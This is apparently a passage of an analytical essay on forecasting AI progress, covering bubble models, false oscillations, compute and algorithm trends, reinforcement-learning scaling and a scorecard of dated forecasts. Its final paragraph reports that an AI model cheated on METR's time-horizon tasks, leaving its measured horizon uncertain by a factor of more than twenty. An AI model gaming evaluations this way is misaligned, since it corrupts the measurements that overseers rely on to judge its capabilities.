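The LPPLS model assumes that traders copy each other. AI capability has feedback loops too, since good results attract investment and AI now helps develop the next AI models. Those loops could make growth faster than exponential. But they work through research and engineering, which take months, and nothing in them produces oscillations that speed up as a fixed date approaches.

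Adoption is closer to the LPPLS model because firms imitate each other, as the Bass model assumes. But in the Bass model growth slows as fewer potential adopters remain, while in the LPPLS model it accelerates until the bubble ends.

The no-arbitrage condition has no counterpart in AI capability or adoption data. Nobody can buy a time horizon today and sell it next month, and AI doesn't have to improve faster to compensate for the risk of a setback. The same is true of the share of firms using AI. Without this condition, a growing risk of collapse has no effect on growth, so the derivation stops at its second step.

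In a bubble, an asset's price also exceeds what the asset is worth. A measured capability has no separate "true value" to exceed. If the measurement is wrong, the remedy is a better test. Adoption can overshoot to some extent if firms buy AI because their competitors do, then cancel when it proves useless.

Asset prices can crash, as when two Chinese indices lost over 40% of their value in about ten weeks. A frontier series cannot fall, because it tracks the best result to date, which still counts if the company withdraws the model. Adoption can fall, though the apparent dip among large US firms in 2025 was within sampling error.

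In the derivation, the price grows only because holders stand to lose a fraction k in a crash. If k is zero, B is also zero and the model predicts no growth. Applying the model to a frontier series therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the series can level off, even though Sornette's group allows a bubble to end that way instead of in a crash.

The AI series also have far too few data points. Feigenbaum had 1,959 daily prices for the run-up to the 1987 crash, and Brée and colleagues had 834. METR's suite 1.1 had 11 record-setting models at launch. Fitting a straight line to 11 points leaves nine degrees of freedom, while fitting the LPPLS formula leaves four. The Census Bureau's biweekly survey has more data, with about 80 values since September 2023, but its question changed in November 2025, which splits them into two series.

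The filters would also largely determine any critical date that an analyst reported as a warning. The six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 span 986 days, so any fit that passed would have to put the critical date within 329 days of the last release, by 19 October 2026. Three weeks after that date, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

None of the curves that METR, Epoch AI and Moss compared on capability data has a log-periodic term.

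### False oscillations

Anyone who fits such a term to AI data is likely to find oscillations, because the way people build a frontier series can create them. Suppose AI improves at a steady rate, but growing competition makes companies release record-setting models more often, at intervals of 16, 8, 4 and 2 months. The best score to date stays flat between releases and then jumps back to the steady trend. Each flat stretch is half as long as the one before, and each jump is half as large.

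This sawtooth is log-periodic, with ω = 9.1, in the middle of the usual range. It converges on a date two months after the last release, when nothing special happens. The steady trend corresponds to m = 1, which the filters should reject. But with only a handful of models, one or two lucky scores could pull the estimated m below 0.9.

Random noise can have the same effect, as Huang, Johansen and colleagues, including Sornette, showed in a study of earthquakes, *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (1999). When errors accumulate over time, their fast fluctuations mostly cancel, leaving the slow ones. In a series of limited length, the strongest remaining wave typically completes about one and a half cycles. If the data points also become denser towards a certain date, so that they are roughly evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time to or from it, the wave looks log-periodic.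 Huang and colleagues found that this artefact explained almost all of the apparent log-periodicity in 27 aftershock sequences.

One of their examples of uneven data resembles the data on frontier AI models. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, scientists reconstructed earlier changes in the groundwater from dated bottles of local mineral water. Shops had sold most of the older bottles, so the samples became denser towards the date of the earthquake. METR's frontier series likewise has only three models from before 2023 and many more from recent years. It probably accumulates noise too, since an unexpectedly good training method carries over to later models. The most common artefact has one and a half cycles, or three half-waves, so it would pass the filter meant to exclude noise, which requires at least 2.5 half-waves.

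### What the comparison can contribute

It is worth testing whether AI growth is faster than exponential, and this doesn't require the full log-periodic model. Setting C to zero removes the oscillations and leaves a smooth curve with four parameters, which an analyst can compare with a straight line on the log scale, as with the hyperbolas earlier. Four parameters are still a lot for 11 models, but the test doesn't depend on detecting oscillations in them. Unlike a hyperbola, this curve stays finite at its critical date.

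Share prices could also affect AI progress directly. If AI shares fell sharply, companies would find it harder to raise money and might build fewer data centres, which would slow the growth of computing power and, after a delay, of capability. Wang and Chen write that a fall in valuations can worsen financing conditions and that a cut in spending by the big cloud companies would spread to their suppliers, but they don't estimate the effect on AI progress.

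The size of that effect depends on how much investment falls and for how long. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital spending rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or roughly 16% a year. If a crash froze spending at the 2026 level, spending in 2031 would be less than half the forecast. Companies would still be spending $765 billion a year, though, so even a severe financial shock might only slow capability growth.

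Cause and effect can also run the other way, since disappointing models could bring down share prices. In either case, the two curves can have very different shapes. Many internet companies of the late 1990s never earned the profits needed to justify their share prices, but the internet itself became central to the economy.

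## Forecasting a slowdown from trends and from inputs

Structural break tests need data from after a change, so they can't forecast a slowdown that hasn't begun. Such a forecast can instead draw on how long trends usually last, or on the computing power, money and research that drive AI progress.

### How long trends last

Scott Alexander's default on Astral Codex Ten, that a trend we don't understand will last about as long again, assumes that we come across the trend at a random point in its life. The fraction u of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a trend of age a has a total length of a/u. That total exceeds a + s whenever u is below a/(a + s), so

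P(the trend lasts at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. It has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. Its median remaining life is seven years, and the mean is infinite.

The exponent need not be 1. With exponent k the formula becomes (a/(a + s))^k, and a higher k means that trends die younger. At k = 2, the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is 2.9 years instead of seven. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years of May 2026:

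| Start of the trend | Age, years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| April 2024, the bend in the ECI | 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The start date behind the 22% figure doesn't fit Alexander's wording of the rule, which counts from the last time the trend changed shape. By that wording the count starts in 2024, which gives a 50% chance of another change by May 2028. The rule also covers changes in either direction, and the last one was an acceleration, so neither 22% nor 50% is the probability of a slowdown.

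People also wait until a trend has become impressive to ask how long it will last, so they probably ask later in its life, on average, than if they had picked a moment at random.

A bigger objection is that we do know something about AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and finds that the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Seven more years at that rate would take AI spending to about 40% of today's world output. So the default overestimates how long any trend that needs spending to keep growing this fast will last, unless AI makes the world economy much larger. The default is most useful against someone who expects a plateau within months but can't say what would cause it.

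### Compute plus algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the process behind the trend. They treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model (C) multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms (A). Writing g for a growth rate,

g(horizon) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

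They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. They also estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the sum in brackets is ln 4 + ln 3.5 = 2.64, and the horizon doubles every 211 days. This is close to METR's original 212 days because they derived the 3.5 by subtracting the contribution of compute from METR's trend, so the match is not evidence for the model.

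Now suppose compute growth halves, from fourfold a year to twofold. The effect depends on what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures the returns to it, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). If experiments are the only input, halving the growth of compute halves the rate of algorithmic progress and the growth of the horizon. If the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, the calculated fall in horizon growth is about 45%.

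| What drives algorithms | Fall in the horizon's growth rate | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that slows; still 3.5-fold a year | 26% | 286 days |
| Compute and researchers | 45% | 384 days |
| Compute only | 50% | 422 days |

One test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share training methods. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute over about four orders of magnitude, with an R-squared of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample.

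Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

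These dates depend on a fixed ratio between the growth rates of horizons and compute, and that ratio has already changed. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of about fivefold a year to the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, while horizon growth has sped up since 2024. METR also ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A slowdown in compute growth would probably still slow progress, but progress would start from a faster pace and might slow by a smaller proportion.

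### When power, chips or money would run short

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI's 2024 study of the physical limits, concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will be feasible by 2030, limited first by electric power and then by chip manufacturing. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit is 400 times higher, and the trend would reach it in spring 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year.

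According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, a later Epoch AI study also predicted that companies would have more trouble getting electricity than chips or money. It projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

Construction time could slow growth before any of these limits do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) notes that a company can rent chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money have to wait longer at each step. Together, these delays push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

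The leading companies haven't slowed yet. That forecast started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Epoch AI also finds that newly added AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant.

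The top AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Slowing from fourfold to threefold annual growth reduces the logarithmic growth rate by 21%, and slowing from fourfold to 2.5-fold reduces it by 34%. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion, a doubling time of 131 days would become 165 or 198 days.

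That would be a clear slowdown but far from a plateau. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even if spending stays flat, the stock of chips will keep growing for years and the chips will keep improving.

Money could run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that point, further growth in spending depends on lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that all the main inputs would keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from the trend.

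### Will the gains from reinforcement learning fade?

Another forecast is that progress will slow even if growth in total compute doesn't. When companies began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, they used very little compute for it, so they could multiply that amount quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1, which came out four months earlier. If compute for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute in about a year. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

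The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because it made up a small share of the cost of training. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total bill. Once it costs as much as the rest, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient. Using OpenAI's published results, he calculates that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer. Once the cheap increases in reinforcement learning run out, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. The fast trend since 2024 would then be a one-off, and horizons would go back to doubling about every seven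 months during 2026 or 2027.

The predicted slowdown didn't happen in 2026. The best ECI score in November was above the earlier trend, the doubling time for horizons was about 110 days according to a second-hand report, and Anthropic's progress had sped up. A slowdown could still come in 2027. If Anthropic sped up because it scaled reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suggests, its acceleration would also fade about a year after OpenAI's. Outsiders can't check how close each company is to that slowdown, because companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute.

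Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome in a 2025 article, noting that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if the early gains had come more from better data and algorithms than from raw compute.

The cost of longer reasoning is also falling faster than one might expect from Ord's argument. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in agent capacity takes three years, compared with nearly five for raw computing capacity, though a growing number of users will take up much of the added capacity.

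### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of researchers, human or AI, never limits progress, so their main model leaves no room for AI to speed up its own development. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, includes that feedback. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks, the human researchers L can concentrate on the rest, and research output is

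R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

In Kwa's model, automating half of the tasks doubles the effective number of researchers, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The automated fraction follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly each year after that, and that growth in the number of human researchers drops to 10% a year. Even with slower growth in both inputs, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

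In this model, automation softens a compute slowdown but can't replace compute growth indefinitely, because the exponents limit its effect. With α = 0.21 and ζ = 0.69, near the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies research output by 2.3. A 3.3-fold increase in compute, about 15 months of growth at the pre-2029 rate, would have the same effect. METR likewise finds that compute growth contributes more to research output than labour does.

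Kwa describes a wall as a scenario in which growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find nothing new to spend their resources on. In the simulations, 99% automation arrives after 2036 only if ideas rapidly become harder to find and AI also needs more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating 50% of research to 73%.

Kwa chose the constants by making educated guesses and couldn't test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. That makes the late-2026 evidence from Anthropic especially valuable. METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. If the doubled pace lasts and a compute slowdown then halves it, Anthropic will return to its 2024 and 2025 pace.

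### The record of dated forecasts

Several forecasts made since early 2025 are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve: METR's seven-month doubling | Somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | Too low; about 40 hours, second-hand |
| Curve: hyperbolas, August 2025 | Infinite horizon by November 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
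| Curve: Wharton logistic, February 2026 | Ceiling of about 3.6 hours | Wrong within months |
| Inputs: Epoch AI on reasoning models, May 2025 | Progress may slow once reinforcement learning catches up, perhaps by 2026 | No slowdown visible |
| Inputs: Epoch AI on lead times, 2025 | Compute growth slows soon | Not yet at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Inputs: Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | One-month horizon in 2033 | Not due; early part of the path too low |
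| Forecaster: Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | Near the top of the range |
| Forecaster: Cotra, February 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too high |
| Forecaster: Todd, spring 2026 | About 40 hours for Mythos Preview, and 6 at 80% success | Too high; 17 and 3 |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports both forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The first range, 15 to 40 hours, was meant to have a 60% chance of being right and spans a factor of about 1.6 either side of the median. For one year ahead, the six-model fit gives a similar factor of 1.8 if the frontier returns to a fixed trend, but nearly 3 if shocks are permanent. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with a horizon of about 12 hours, and within weeks Cotra raised the forecast more than fourfold. Judged by the second-hand figure, the original forecast was closer than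 the revised one.

Todd inferred the Mythos Preview figures from Anthropic's index. Metavert gives METR's estimates as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The interval for the 80% estimate just includes Todd's figure of 6 hours.

Other forecasters have also changed the direction of their revisions with the latest models. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. In 2026, Redwood Research nearly doubled Greenblatt's probability of that happening by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little below 30%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Eleven months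 later, METR reported the doubling at Anthropic, which thezvi places several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

Most of the forecasts that implied slow progress have been too low so far. But they all cover the same fast period, so they amount to little more than a single test, and the table can't show which method is best. The input models have barely been tested, because they predict what happens if compute growth slows, and it hasn't slowed at the leading companies. Their dates in the 2030s also need much wider intervals than forecasts for the end of 2026, since forecast errors grow with the time horizon.

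### What would confirm or refute each forecast

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration default | Among many seven-year-old trends, about 22% end within two years | A clearly different share |
| Logistic ceiling | A year of major releases near the ceiling | A model whose whole interval lies above it |
| Compute slowdown | Compute growth falls and capability growth falls in proportion | Compute growth falls and capability growth doesn't |
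| Fading reinforcement learning | ECI growth returns to about 8 points a year by the end of 2027 while total compute keeps growing | Growth of 14 points a year or more throughout 2027 |
| AI feedback makes up for lost compute | The pace holds after compute growth falls | The pace falls with compute even as automation rises |

The duration default gives a probability for a whole class of trends, so one trend can't refute it. The compute forecast stays untested while compute keeps growing at its old rate. If that growth lasts through 2027, continued fast progress that year would not count against the forecast.

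Some of these changes would take a long time to detect. A fall in ECI growth from 14 points a year to 8 would take about 11 months to detect with 80% probability, assuming monthly releases that scatter by 2 points and a known date for the change. If the top companies slowed to threefold compute growth, ECI growth might fall only to about 11 points a year, which would take about a year and a half to detect.

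Time horizons are a worse guide for now, partly because of cheating. Metavert reports that METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Adopting a stricter rule for scoring cheating could therefore look like a slowdown, so evaluators need to apply the same rule to every model in the series.
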